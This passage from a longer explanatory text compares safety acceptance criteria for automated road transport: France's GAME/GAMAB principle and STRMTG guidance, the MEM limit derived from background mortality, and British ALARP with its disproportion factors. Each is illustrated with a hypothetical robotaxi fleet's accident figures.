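France extended the principle to roads in 2021. STRMTG's *Administrative regulations for automated road transport systems* lists the legal steps: a mobility law in 2019, an ordinance in April 2021 and a decree in June 2021. The decree's provisions on transport systems, now in the Transport Code, cover services that run automated vehicles on a predefined route or in a predefined zone, such as a shuttle line or a robotaxi fleet, but not private cars with an automated motorway mode.

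Article R. 3152-2 of the code requires the overall level of safety to be "au moins équivalent au niveau de sécurité existant" (at least equivalent to the existing level of safety), or to that of systems that provide comparable services or functions. The comparison must take into account current standards and good practice (the "règles de l'art"), experience with the comparable systems, and foreseeable traffic on the route. If no comparable system exists, a specific safety study can establish the level of safety instead.

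The article lists users, operating staff and third parties. It does not specify whether each group must be as safe as before or only the three combined. Even a separate test for third parties might not protect pedestrians, because third parties also include people in other cars. In the example fleet, pedestrian deaths rise from 0.20 to 0.30 a year, but a large enough safety gain for people in other cars could offset that increase in the third-party total.

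According to the Ministère de l’Écologie, the organiser of the service decides whether to approve the system, after a safety demonstration and an opinion from an approved assessment body. STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) explains how to make the demonstration ("STRA" is the French abbreviation for automated road transport systems). The guide is not binding, but regulators presume that applicants who follow it comply with the principle. Applicants take each danger in turn and have three ways to deal with it:

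- They follow a regulation or recognised technical standard for such systems. This takes priority wherever one exists.
- They compare the system with an existing one, list every difference, and show that none of the differences makes it less safe.
- They analyse the risk in detail, borrowing standards from other kinds of transport where these fit.

Much of a GAME demonstration therefore consists of meeting standards, without comparing accident totals. For metros and trams, STRMTG considers a purely numerical proof unsuitable for a whole system because too many factors are involved.

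A shuttle may be judged against several references when its standards are borrowed from other systems. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) suggests a tram standard for braking with standing passengers, a bus regulation for slippery floors, and driverless metros for a fire on board, since they also have no staff on the spot. These references can conflict, because a braking limit that keeps standing passengers from falling might prevent the shuttle from stopping in time for a pedestrian. STRMTG therefore advises applicants to use as few references as possible.

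### Which systems can serve as a reference

For a direct comparison, STRMTG requires a reference system that has run for at least two years with a good record, normally in France or elsewhere in the EU. In the metro and tram guide, a good record means that no accident or near miss has revealed a safety defect. Such a record gives little information about the death rate, and two years is too short to estimate it well anyway. The example fleet, at 0.42 deaths a year, has about a 43% chance of causing no deaths in two years.

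The reference must also be of the same type, so applicants compare metros with metros and automated road systems with other automated road systems. The first driverless shuttle of its kind therefore has no eligible reference and needs the detailed analysis instead. But that analysis can include a numerical target based on accident data from conventional transport, in which case human-driven vehicles still serve as the reference.

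### A shuttle compared with a bus and a car

STRMTG's technical guide gives the following French rates for 2015 to 2019, in fatal accidents per billion vehicle-kilometres. The targets in the last column are one fifth of the observed rates, for reasons explained below.

| Reference | Observed rate | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways and similar roads | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| National roads | 7.92 | 1.58 |
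| Other roads | 6.31 | 1.26 |
| Urban public transport | 28.4 | 5.68 |

These figures are rough proxies for cars and buses, because the road figures include all vehicle types and the public transport figure covers whole urban networks.

Suppose a driverless shuttle on city streets has 15 fatal accidents per billion kilometres. It passes if compared with public transport, which has 28.4, but fails if compared with traffic on "other roads", which has 6.31.

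Part of the gap between the two references probably arises because buses run on crowded streets, while "other roads" include quiet country ones. The counting also differs, because a crash between two cars counts once against the distance that both cars drive, while a crash between a bus and a car counts in full against the bus network.

Buses also carry more people. Suppose a bus carries 15 people on average, a car 1.3 and the shuttle 4. Per billion passenger-kilometres, the rates become about 1.9 for the bus, 4.9 for the car and 3.8 for the shuttle. The shuttle now fails against the bus and passes against the car, so both results have reversed even though the vehicles haven't changed.

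STRMTG sets targets per vehicle-kilometre or per hour of operation, which suits engineers who have to limit how often a vehicle goes wrong. The passenger-based figure is a better guide for deciding whether to replace a bus line, because replacing each bus with about four of these shuttles would roughly double the fatal accidents on the line, even though each shuttle has about half the bus's rate.

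### From "equivalent" to five times safer

STRMTG sets its targets by multiplying the observed rates by 0.2, partly to represent a competent and careful driver instead of an average one, and partly to reflect the EU's goal of reducing road accidents. The guide gives no breakdown of this factor. In the numerical part of the French guidance, "at least equivalent" therefore means five times as safe as traffic was from 2015 to 2019.

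The shuttle, at 15, misses both the public transport target and the target for other roads. The example robotaxi fleet has 3.5 fatal accidents per billion kilometres. If each kills one person, the fleet meets the public transport target of 5.68, but its rate is nearly three times the target of 1.26 for other roads, which is the more natural comparison for a taxi service. A fleet that is 30% safer than its city's human drivers could therefore satisfy PRB and still miss this target by a wide margin. Applicants may combine the references or propose other accident data if they can show that the data fit their service better. Because the targets are so far apart, the result depends heavily on whether the assessment body accepts the applicant's choice.

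Record-keeping also affects the targets. French police records miss many non-fatal accidents, so STRMTG multiplies the non-fatal rates for roads by about three and leaves the public transport rate unchanged. This reduces the gap between public transport and other roads from more than fivefold to about 1.6-fold. Without the correction, a robotaxi fleet that reported every minor injury would have to match a rate for human drivers that left out many of theirs.

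Applicants then subtract the accidents that do not suit a numerical target, such as those due to mechanical failure or staff mistakes, and those that a competent driver could not reasonably avoid. They divide what remains among the dangerous situations that the system could cause:

sum over all situations of (rate of the situation × probability that it leads to an accident) ≤ target

Suppose running red lights is allotted 0.1 fatal accidents per billion kilometres, and one in twenty red-light violations causes a fatal accident. The vehicles may then run a red light at most twice per billion kilometres. For the whole example fleet, that is about once every four years.

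### Why the bar rises

Each accepted system can become the reference for the next. Suppose the example city licenses its first robotaxi fleet, which would cause 0.42 deaths a year where human drivers would cause 0.6. Two years later, a second company applies with a fleet that would cause 0.5 deaths over the same distance. It passes PRB, because human drivers would still cause 0.6, but it fails GAMAB, because the first fleet is now the obvious reference. If a third company achieves 0.3, later applicants will have to match that under GAMAB.

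The comparison alone keeps safety from getting worse but doesn't require it to improve. In France, the pressure to improve comes from the règles de l'art, which require an applicant to identify where standards have advanced since the reference system was designed, and either meet the newer standards or justify the difference. For metros and trams, STRMTG also prefers a recently opened system as the reference. When an operator modifies only part of a system, such as a sensor, the newer standards apply only to that part.

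Like a tenfold safety requirement, a rising safety standard can lead to more road deaths by keeping out fleets that are already safer than human drivers, unless licensed companies can expand to take their place. A city that rejects a robotaxi fleet may have only human drivers to fall back on, whereas a railway can often keep running its existing trains, which are about as safe as the standard requires. The rule also protects the first company from competitors who are still learning.

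### How GAMAB differs from positive risk balance

GAMAB accepts a system that is exactly as safe as its reference, whereas PRB requires less harm than human driving. With human driving as the reference, a fleet that caused 0.6 deaths a year in the example city would satisfy GAMAB but fail PRB. The difference hardly matters in practice, because no realistic accident record could distinguish 0.60 from 0.59. The "au moins" in GAMAB means "at least", although *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes GAMAB as requiring a new system to "exceed" existing ones, which would remove the difference.

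The nature of the reference matters more. A tram line is an engineered system with design documents, maintenance rules and known limits, so engineers can examine every difference between two tram designs. Human drivers vary widely in skill and have no design documents, so PRB has to rely on crash statistics or simulated models of drivers. Where a close enough reference exists, engineers applying GAMAB can therefore have much better evidence before launch.

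Such references have been scarce for automated driving, which may be one reason why PRB has received more attention there than GAMAB (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023, *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*). As more robotaxi fleets build up a record, engineers will have more automated systems to compare.

### If nothing comparable came before

Simon Burton, a safety director at Bosch, raises a more basic objection in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020). One could argue that an ADS is a fundamentally new technology and does not replace the human driver, which would leave no earlier system to compare it with.

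The usual reply is that an ADS replaces a transport service, whatever technology provided it before. Someone who takes a driverless shuttle to the station would otherwise have gone by bus, taxi or car. The French article supports this reading because it refers to comparable "services or functions", and EU rules refer to "comparable transport services". STRMTG adds that the duty is to compare levels of safety, not necessarily the systems themselves.

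This reply works for the total risk, although someone still has to decide which service the shuttle replaces. It works less well for hazards that the old service did not have. Burton imagines an ADS that is more likely than a human driver to hit motorway construction workers because it misclassifies them. Such workers are rare, so the total risk barely changes and the system could pass, but Burton doubts that courts or the public would tolerate it. STRMTG partly addresses such cases by treating its numerical targets as averages. An operator who meets the target must still deal with any situation where the system is unusually dangerous, for example by changing a junction or keeping the vehicles off the road in bad weather.

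Conventional buses and taxis provide no benchmark accident rate for some new hazards, such as a software fault that affects every vehicle at once. STRMTG's detailed analysis is meant to find such hazards by tracing possible accidents back to their causes and following each possible malfunction forward to its consequences. Where there are too few data to set a numerical target, applicants class each risk as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. They may leave a risk at "tolerable" only if they can show that reducing it further is not reasonably possible, because the necessary measures would call the system's existence into question. For these hazards, the French principle no longer involves a comparison with an existing system and comes closer to ALARP.

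## MEM, a limit set by background mortality

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) limits how much one technical system may add to a person's risk of death in a year, so it can apply where there is no existing system for the comparison GAMAB requires. According to Haugen and Rausand, German engineers use it for transport systems.

### Deriving the limit

The derivation has three steps:

1. Find the lowest yearly death rate of any age group, written R_m. Rail engineers put it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person, or two deaths a year among 10,000 children aged 5 to 15.
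2. Divide it by 20, on the assumption that each person faces risks from about that many technical systems.
3. Require that the new system add no more than the result to anyone's yearly risk of death.

R ≤ R_m / 20 = (2 × 10⁻⁴) / 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

This is one death a year among 100,000 equally exposed people. Haugen and Rausand give both the starting rate and the result. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) includes the division by 20 and attributes it to the rail standard EN 50126.

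To set a limit for injuries, somebody has to decide how many injuries are as bad as a death. Junietz and colleagues assume a factor of ten between neighbouring levels of severity, which gives a limit for one system of 10⁻⁴ severe injuries and 10⁻³ lighter ones per person per year. The factor roughly fits German motorways, where accidents with severe injuries are about 12 times as frequent as fatal ones, and accidents with lighter injuries are about four times as frequent as those with severe injuries. Junietz cautions in *Microscopic and Macroscopic Risk Metrics for the Safety Validation of Automated Driving* (2019) that better crash protection could change these ratios, and that a fatal accident is not necessarily ten times worse than a severe injury.

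### Passengers and bystanders of the example fleet

Suppose a regular robotaxi passenger in the example city rides 300 hours a year. Dividing 10⁻⁵ by 300 gives a permitted risk of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. If every car always carried one passenger, the fleet's 4 million hours would serve about 13,300 such people, and the limit would allow 0.13 passenger deaths a year.

The fleet causes 0.42 deaths a year, of which 0.30 are pedestrians. Even if the other 0.12 were all its own passengers, the fleet would just meet the limit. Human driving would exceed the limit by half if 0.2 of its 0.6 deaths were people inside the cars that the fleet would replace. MEM can therefore be stricter than positive risk balance for passengers.

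The result depends on the 300 hours a year. An attendant who spent 1,500 hours a year in the cars would need an hourly risk five times lower, and since the limit is meant to protect everyone, it should be calculated for the heaviest user. Aviation shows how much exposure can matter. Junietz and colleagues put the rate of fatal airline accidents at about one per ten million flights. If nobody survives such an accident, a person who flies twice a year has a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷, far below the limit, while a person who flies out and back every week has a risk of about 10⁻⁵, which is roughly the limit.

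The result is very different for bystanders. If each of the million residents may face an added risk of 10⁻⁵ a year, the fleet may kill ten of them a year. Human drivers would kill 0.6 people over the same distance, so a fleet almost 17 times as deadly to bystanders as human drivers would satisfy MEM.

Both results come from the same formula:

permitted deaths = limit per person × number of people exposed

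Even a modest hourly risk is enough for passengers to reach the MEM limit, because they are few and each spends hundreds of hours in the cars. The risk to bystanders is spread over many residents who each meet a robotaxi only briefly, so the cars would have to be extremely dangerous before the average resident's risk reached 10⁻⁵. If the city had ten million residents, MEM would permit 100 bystander deaths a year from the same 1,000 robotaxis driving the same distance.

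Applying the limit to the most exposed bystander, such as the bicycle courier with ten times the average exposure, helps but is not enough. Keeping the courier's risk at 10⁻⁵ keeps the average resident's at 10⁻⁶, which still allows one death a year, more than human driving causes. A city can use an individual limit to check whether anyone bears too much risk, but it needs another criterion to decide whether too many people die.

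### Accidents that kill many people at once

The limit of 10⁻⁵ also doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare disasters. Ten deaths a year could mean ten separate collisions each year, or one accident that kills 1,000 people every century. Each resident's average yearly risk would be the same.

The British regulator's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths is one in 5,000 years. In the example city, a limit of 10⁻⁵ per resident would allow an accident with 50 deaths every five years, a thousand times as often. The rail version of MEM therefore lowers the permitted individual risk when a single accident could kill many people.

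Surveys of accepted risk give some support for such a reduction. In a 1986 book that Junietz and colleagues draw on, A. F. Fritzsche found that people accept about a tenth as much risk from major technologies, such as chemical plants and nuclear power, as from train or plane crashes. This is partly because of the possible number of deaths, but also because people see little personal benefit in these plants and have no control over them. For the example fleet, the reduction would matter only if the authorities counted many crashes from one software fault as a single accident.

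### Which death rate to start from

Accounts of MEM differ on which deaths to include in the starting rate. Haugen and Rausand count only deaths from technical causes. Junietz and colleagues use the death rate from all causes at about age ten. *Different types of risk analysis* (2018), a blog post for embedded software engineers, compares the added risk with the death rate of the whole population.

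These definitions can give very different limits. If 1% of the population dies each year, a twentieth of that is 5 × 10⁻⁴, fifty times the rail figure. If only a third of deaths at age ten had technical causes, the limit would be a third of the one that Junietz and colleagues calculate. The definition by technical causes is also confusing because "endogenous" usually means "arising from within", which suggests disease. Junietz notes that German mortality statistics do not separate endogenous from exogenous causes, so anyone using them has to work with total mortality.

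The case for using the safest age group is that it gives the most cautious baseline. An extra risk of 10⁻⁵ raises a child's annual death rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ by 5%, but it raises an older person's much higher rate by a smaller percentage. A system that adds proportionally little to a child's risk will therefore add proportionally little to anyone else's.

But a low death rate among children doesn't show how much risk people should accept from a taxi. If the baseline rate includes disease, a new vaccine that saves many children would require railways and robotaxis to become safer, even if transport hadn't changed. A country with poor medical care could also permit more dangerous robotaxis than one with good care. Counting only deaths from technical causes avoids this, but then a country with many farm and traffic accidents gets a more permissive limit, and its poor safety record would be used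 to justify accepting more risk.

Junietz and colleagues defend their updated MEM limit, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, by noting that it is close to the 10⁻⁶ that Fritzsche found people accept for involuntary risks. But this compares an updated figure with an old one. Fritzsche's figure is about as old as the original MEM limit of 10⁻⁵, and Junietz and colleagues themselves divide it by four later in the paper to update it. If both figures are old or both are updated, MEM permits ten times the risk that people accept involuntarily. The MEM limit is much closer to the accepted level for risks at work, which Fritzsche put at 10⁻⁵.

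### The limit with today's child mortality

EN 50126 uses death rates from the 1980s, but fewer children die now. Junietz puts the current minimum death rate in Germany, at about age ten, at roughly 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Dividing by 20 gives an updated limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, a quarter of the old one.

For the example fleet, the change looks like this:

| | Passenger deaths per year | Bystander deaths per year |
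|---|---|---|
| Permitted at 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 10 |
| Permitted at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| Example fleet | 0 to 0.12 | 0.30 to 0.42 |

The last row gives ranges because 0.12 deaths could be among either the fleet's own passengers or other road users. The fleet passes the old limit however those deaths are divided, but it passes the new one only if its own passengers account for no more than about a quarter of them. The bystander limit is still far too loose to have any effect.

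The choice of mortality table can therefore determine whether the fleet may operate. Junietz and colleagues say that the rates also differ by sex and birth cohort. A regulator adopting MEM would have to specify the table and decide whether to update the limit as mortality falls. Updating it would gradually raise the safety standard for passengers, but the pace would depend on children's health and accidents, not on what car makers could achieve.

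### Why one twentieth

Junietz and colleagues justify the fraction on the grounds that people normally face risks from several technical systems. This is a good reason to give each system only part of the total, but not to set that part at a twentieth. Assuming ten systems instead of twenty would raise the old limit to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and assuming fifty would lower it to 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The meaning of the fraction also depends on which deaths R_m covers. If R_m covers only deaths from technical causes, a twentieth is an average share of the technical risk that children already face. If R_m covers all deaths, each new system at the limit might add an insignificant risk, as the principle requires, but twenty of them would together add 2 × 10⁻⁴ and double a child's risk of dying.

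Somebody also has to decide what counts as one system. Suppose the example city's fleet grows to 40,000 cars with no change in safety. Pedestrian deaths rise from 0.30 to 12 a year, exceeding the old limit of ten. If four companies ran 10,000 cars each, each would cause three deaths a year and stay within its own limit, though the total would still be 12. A city could prevent this by treating all automated driving as one system. But it would then have to divide the allowance among the companies, and a careful company might have to shrink its fleet because a competitor was careless.

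MEM also has a strength as the fleet grows, because the risk it permits for a bystander stays the same however many cars there are. Each car therefore has to become safer as the number of cars increases. Under positive risk balance, the permitted number of deaths rises with every kilometre the fleet drives, because human drivers would have caused more deaths over the longer distance too.

### The case for a fixed limit

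With a fixed limit, an engineer still has to estimate the new system's risk, but doesn't have to argue about which driver, bus or tram it replaces.

The limit also protects people whose risk would be hidden in a total, such as Burton's motorway construction workers. Suppose a region has 2,000 of them and an automated driving system kills one every ten years. Each worker's yearly risk is then 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the old MEM limit, and saving any number of car passengers would not offset it.

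This protection has a gap, because MEM permits any increase in a person's risk that stays within the limit. Suppose the example city has 5,000 wheelchair users, of whom human drivers kill an average of 0.01 a year and a robotaxi fleet would kill 0.05. Their individual risk would rise from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, which is still within the old limit. A wheelchair user could reasonably complain that the city had made the streets five times as dangerous for her, but she would have no grounds for objection under MEM. The updated limit would give her grounds only because her risk had passed 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

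### Separate limits for users and bystanders

MEM sets the same limit for someone who chooses to ride in a robotaxi and someone who has to cross the street in front of it. This makes some sense because most people are both, and a single limit can cover all the ways a system might kill them. If the example fleet's 0.12 other deaths were all passengers, a regular passenger who also walked an average amount would have a combined risk of about 9.3 × 10⁻⁶, just under the old limit.

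Yet people treat voluntary and involuntary risks differently. Fritzsche found that they accept risks of up to 10⁻² a year in voluntary activities such as climbing and motorcycling, ten thousand times the level they accept in involuntary ones. Junietz and colleagues therefore set separate limits for the two kinds of risk in their study of automated driving on German motorways, the most detailed published attempt to apply MEM to automated vehicles.

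For users, they add the MEM allowance to the risk of driving by hand. There is one fatal accident per 660 million kilometres on these motorways, or 1.52 × 10⁻⁹ per kilometre. They assume that a person drives 4,000 motorway kilometres a year and treat each fatal accident as the death of one user:

1.52 × 10⁻⁹ × 4,000 + 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per user per year

This limit is 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ per kilometre, about 40% above the rate for human driving on the same roads. Junietz and colleagues accept the increase because users benefit from the technology. A system at this limit would fail a positive risk balance, and adding the two terms weakens both criteria. If automated driving replaces manual driving, one could equally argue that its risk should stay within what drivers already bear.

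For bystanders, Junietz and colleagues replace the MEM value with the updated figure for involuntary risk, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. This limit applies to the new risk that automation brings, such as systematic software failures and cyberattacks. They leave out any safety benefit to bystanders because they expect people outside the cars to acknowledge it only once the accident statistics are undeniable.

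Since this limit covers all automated cars together, the limit for each car depends on their share of the fleet, μ:

risk per kilometre ≤ 6.25 × 10⁻¹¹ / μ

The user limit is stricter until there are about 1.6 million automated cars on the road in Germany, after which the bystander limit is stricter. This is a reason to start with few cars while their safety is uncertain, because most of the uncertainty then falls on people who chose to use them.

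The calculation assumes motorway driving, but its bystander value can illustrate the effect of a stricter limit in the example city. Applied to all pedestrian deaths, a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per resident per year allows 0.25 deaths a year among a million residents. The fleet, at 0.30 deaths, would fail, while human driving, at 0.20, would pass. MEM's single value is far too high to reveal this danger to pedestrians.

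The right limit for a robotaxi passenger is less clear. Junietz and colleagues treat users of automated cars much like people at work, because users have to buy the system and switch it on. Fritzsche counted train and airline passengers among those exposed involuntarily, and a robotaxi passenger has no more control than they do. If the limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ applied to passengers too, the example fleet could cause only 0.003 passenger deaths a year, or about one every 300 years.

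Neither limit deals with the total number of deaths, so Junietz and colleagues add a third requirement on behalf of society. It starts from the downward trend in fatal motorway accidents under human driving. At first, automation may raise the accident rate above that trend by one standard deviation, about 23 fatal accidents a year. Once all cars are automated, the rate must be three standard deviations below the trend. This requirement compares automated driving with human driving and does not use background mortality.

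Regulators have chosen that comparison too, although the EU's 2022 regulation also gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

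## ALARP, reducing risk until more would cost too much

Under ALARP, a company must reduce a risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", a phrase whose meaning British courts settled in a 1949 lawsuit about a coal mine.

### The case of the mine roof

In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a miner's widow sued the public body that ran Britain's coal mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground travelling road. According to a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr (2017), an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

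Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The law excuses the owner only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

Parliament used the same phrase for most of the duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The older cases still influence how lawyers understand it, according to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*. HSE, the British safety regulator, treats the act's wording, "so far as is reasonably practicable", as the same test as ALARP.

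The test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, so it may have to spend more than the benefit is worth. In the two extreme cases that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives, £1 million is obviously disproportionate for saving five employees from bruised knees but obviously proportionate for preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

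HSE has no formula for the cases in between. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that the regulator gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. By those figures, a safety measure costs too much if its cost is more than three times its benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, or ten times for high risks to the public.

### Three bands of risk

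HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets out the framework in which the regulator applies this test. It divides risks into three bands, with boundaries that serve as guidelines:

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death for one person |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this, for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above this, for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below this, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 |

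A company may not run an activity in the top band, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. In the middle band, the company must assess the risk properly, keep it ALARP and review it from time to time.

Companies have a legal duty to take any reasonably practicable safety measure even when a risk is in ALARP's lowest band, though HSE inspectors would not usually ask for more at that level. Short accounts of ALARP often leave this duty out and say that such risks need no further measures. Gas in British homes killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is inside the lowest band, but HSE still took enforcement action where landlords had skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants in danger.

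If the example city were in Britain, the average resident would be in the lowest band, because the robotaxi fleet causes 0.42 deaths a year among a million residents. But HSE wants companies to assess the risk for hypothetical people with a defined exposure, such as a child who is always in the house nearest to a major hazard. The bicycle courier, with ten times the average exposure, has a risk of 4.2 in a million a year, and a regular passenger's risk could be as high as 9 in a million. Both are in the middle band.

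The upper limit would hardly constrain the fleet. If every resident faced a risk of 1 in 10,000, the fleet would kill 100 people a year. Even ordinary traffic is well below that level. The transport research company TRL (2026) reports 1,538 road deaths in Great Britain in 2025, or roughly one for every 44,000 inhabitants. HSE accepts that its upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities hardest to control. Whether a robotaxi fleet's risk is acceptable therefore depends almost entirely on weighing cost against risk.

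HSE's limit of once in 5,000 years for accidents that kill 50 or more people is worded generally, but it comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those installations just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies the limit directly only to major industrial sites, and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It is at least as doubtful that the limit suits a faulty software update that causes fatal crashes across a city.

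HSE believes that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each, and that companies should spend more to prevent the single large accident. A robotaxi operator that tries each software update on twenty cars before sending it to the other 980 guards against this kind of accident. It should be willing to pay more per expected death prevented for that precaution than for one against ordinary collisions.

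### A sensor at £500 per car

Suppose a better sensor costs £500 per car per year and would prevent 0.1 of the fleet's 0.42 deaths a year.

cost per death averted = (£500 × 1,000 cars) / 0.1 = £5 million

To decide whether that is too much, the operator needs a monetary value for the benefit. British officials use the value of a prevented fatality, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £25 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2.5 million to prevent one expected death. HSE stresses that this is not the value of a real person's life or the compensation due for its loss.

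A transport minister told Parliament in 2002 that his department used a value of £1.14 million, in 2000 prices, for both roads and railways (Hansard, *HC Deb 24 July 2002*, 2002). Adjusting for the rise in prices and incomes since then gives very roughly £2.5 million today, which the example assumes. The official value may also change for other reasons, since the department has said a cross-government group is keeping it under review (answer published by Parallel Parliament).

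The sensor therefore costs twice as much as the deaths it prevents are worth. Whether the operator must fit it depends on the disproportion factor, meaning how far cost may exceed benefit before the excess is gross:

| Disproportion factor | Highest required cost per death averted | Highest required cost per car per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | £2.5 million | £250 |
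| 2 (low risk to the public) | £5 million | £500 |
| 3 (risk to workers) | £7.5 million | £750 |
| 10 (high risk to the public) | £25 million | £2,500 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects the sensor, while a factor of 3 or 10 requires it. With a factor of 2, the sensor's cost is exactly at the limit, so a slightly lower value for a prevented death would excuse the operator from installing it. The rule of thumb doesn't say where "low" public risk ends and "high" begins, so an operator who considers the risk to the average resident and a regulator who considers the risk to the courier could both apply it in good faith and disagree about the sensor.

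Counting only deaths also makes the sensor look worse than it is. HSE expects companies to subtract direct savings, such as less damage to property, from the cost, but not gains from a better reputation. Suppose the sensor saves £150,000 a year in repairs and prevents injuries valued at £100,000. The net cost is then £350,000, which equals the benefit of £250,000 for the deaths plus £100,000 for the injuries, so the operator has to fit the sensor under any factor in the table.

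ALARP may also require the operator to fit the sensor to some cars but not others. Suppose 200 of the cars work in the crowded city centre, where the sensor would prevent 0.06 of the 0.1 deaths. Leaving aside the repairs and injuries, equipping these cars costs £100,000 a year, or about £1.7 million per death averted. Equipping the other 800 costs £10 million per death averted. HSE expects companies to look for such differences, because a measure that costs too much across a whole system may be reasonably practicable where the risk is high or the cost low.

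Comparing several measures is harder. Suppose a simpler sensor costs £100 per car and prevents 0.08 deaths a year. The better sensor prevents only 0.02 more deaths a year for an extra £400,000, or £20 million per additional death averted. HSE tells its inspectors to compare each option with the present situation and to expect the one that leaves the least risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. Read literally, this favours the better sensor, which costs £5 million per death averted compared with having no sensor. But for something still being built, the guidance starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. If that is the simpler sensor, the operator of a new fleet could reject the better one because of the £20 million cost per additional death averted, while the operator of an existing fleet with no sensor might have to buy it. A sensible inspector would probably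 look at the extra cost in both cases.

### What ALARP adds to a comparison with human drivers

The example fleet satisfies positive risk balance (PRB) without the better sensor. If the sensor's price fell to £100 per car, each death averted would cost £1 million, well below the assumed value of a prevented fatality. ALARP would then require the operator to fit the sensor, even if the fleet were already ten times safer than human drivers.

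ALARP, in turn, can allow a fleet that causes more deaths than human drivers, which PRB would rule out. Suppose another fleet would cause 0.9 deaths a year, 50% more than human drivers, and that every possible improvement would cost £50 million per death averted. The average resident's risk would still be below one in a million, and the operator could argue that it had done everything reasonably practicable. The regulator might reply that the operator could choose not to run the fleet, but HSE tells its inspectors that they cannot reject a design if the essence of the business is impossible without it, although it expects such cases to be rare. A city that wants fewer deaths than human drivers cause, as well as all the affordable improvements, therefore has to require both PRB and ALARP.

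The weighing also leaves out what happens to people who don't use the service. HSE says that a railway operator need not consider whether higher fares would push passengers into more dangerous cars, because it controls only its own railway. If the cost of the sensor raised robotaxi fares and a tenth of the fleet's distance went back to human drivers, the equipped robotaxis would cause 0.29 deaths a year over the remaining distance and the human drivers 0.06, for a total of 0.35. The sensor would then save 0.07 lives a year instead of 0.1. HSE leaves such effects to the government, which can weigh them when it decides how strictly to regulate robotaxis.

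### Guidance for automated vehicles

British guidance on automated vehicles has adopted ALARP but allows other approaches. PAS 1881, first published by the British Standards Institution in 2020, specifies what a safety case for automated vehicle trials should contain. Operators who follow it generally argue that they have reduced the trial's risks to as low as reasonably practicable. ALARP suits trials well because the organiser can lower the speed, choose a quieter street or put a second person in the car at little cost.

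*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022) covers commercial services, mainly those using low-speed vehicles such as shuttles. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA wrote it with the University of York and other partners for the Department for Transport, but its recommendations are not necessarily government policy. The report advises against a universal numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Instead, the manufacturer and the operator would each submit a safety case. Manufacturers could base their argument on ALARP, GAMAB, PRB or a comparison with an average or a competent and careful driver, separately or in combination.

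A manufacturer that is free to choose its criterion can argue from PRB and never mention the £100 sensor. The regulator could prevent this by asking every applicant, whatever its main argument, to list the improvements it considered and rejected.

Another recommendation, from HORIBA MIRA, fits ALARP better. It would limit approval to a named route or area, so a system tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not go into service in Milton Keynes. An operator who has to study a particular junction will also find out what it would cost to make it safer.

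### Who knows what a measure costs

In the example, the operator supplies the price of the sensor and probably also the estimate that it would prevent 0.1 deaths a year. If the sensor could prevent anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2 deaths a year, the cost per death averted ranges from £10 million, which is four times the value of a prevented fatality, down to £2.5 million, which equals it. A company that doesn't want to buy the sensor therefore has a reason to choose the low estimate.

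A company that claims a safety measure would cost too much has the burden of proof, so missing data should count against it. HSE expects the company to show how the result of its cost-benefit analysis changes when the assumptions change, and does not accept that analysis as the only argument. Inspectors disregard the extra cost of a deluxe version where a standard one would do. They also disregard whether the company can afford the measure, so a start-up with little cash must meet the same standard as a large manufacturer.

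These rules work best on measures the regulator knows about. The cheapest improvement to a robotaxi is often a software change, and the developer's engineers may be the only people who know it is possible. Its cost is mostly their time and perhaps a delayed launch, which an outsider can hardly check. The British rail industry has far more experience with such calculations and still needed help. After reviewing its methods in 2025, the rail regulator, ORR, described new guidance, analytical tools and training in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2026).

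### Putting a price on a death in court

A written ALARP analysis may count against a company in court outside Britain. After a crash, the victim's lawyer could show a jury that the company had considered a sensor that might have saved the victim, and rejected it because it valued a life at only £2.5 million. Ford faced a similar problem in 1978, when a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages over a Pinto whose fuel system caught fire after a collision. The judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981, criticising Ford for balancing human lives against profits.

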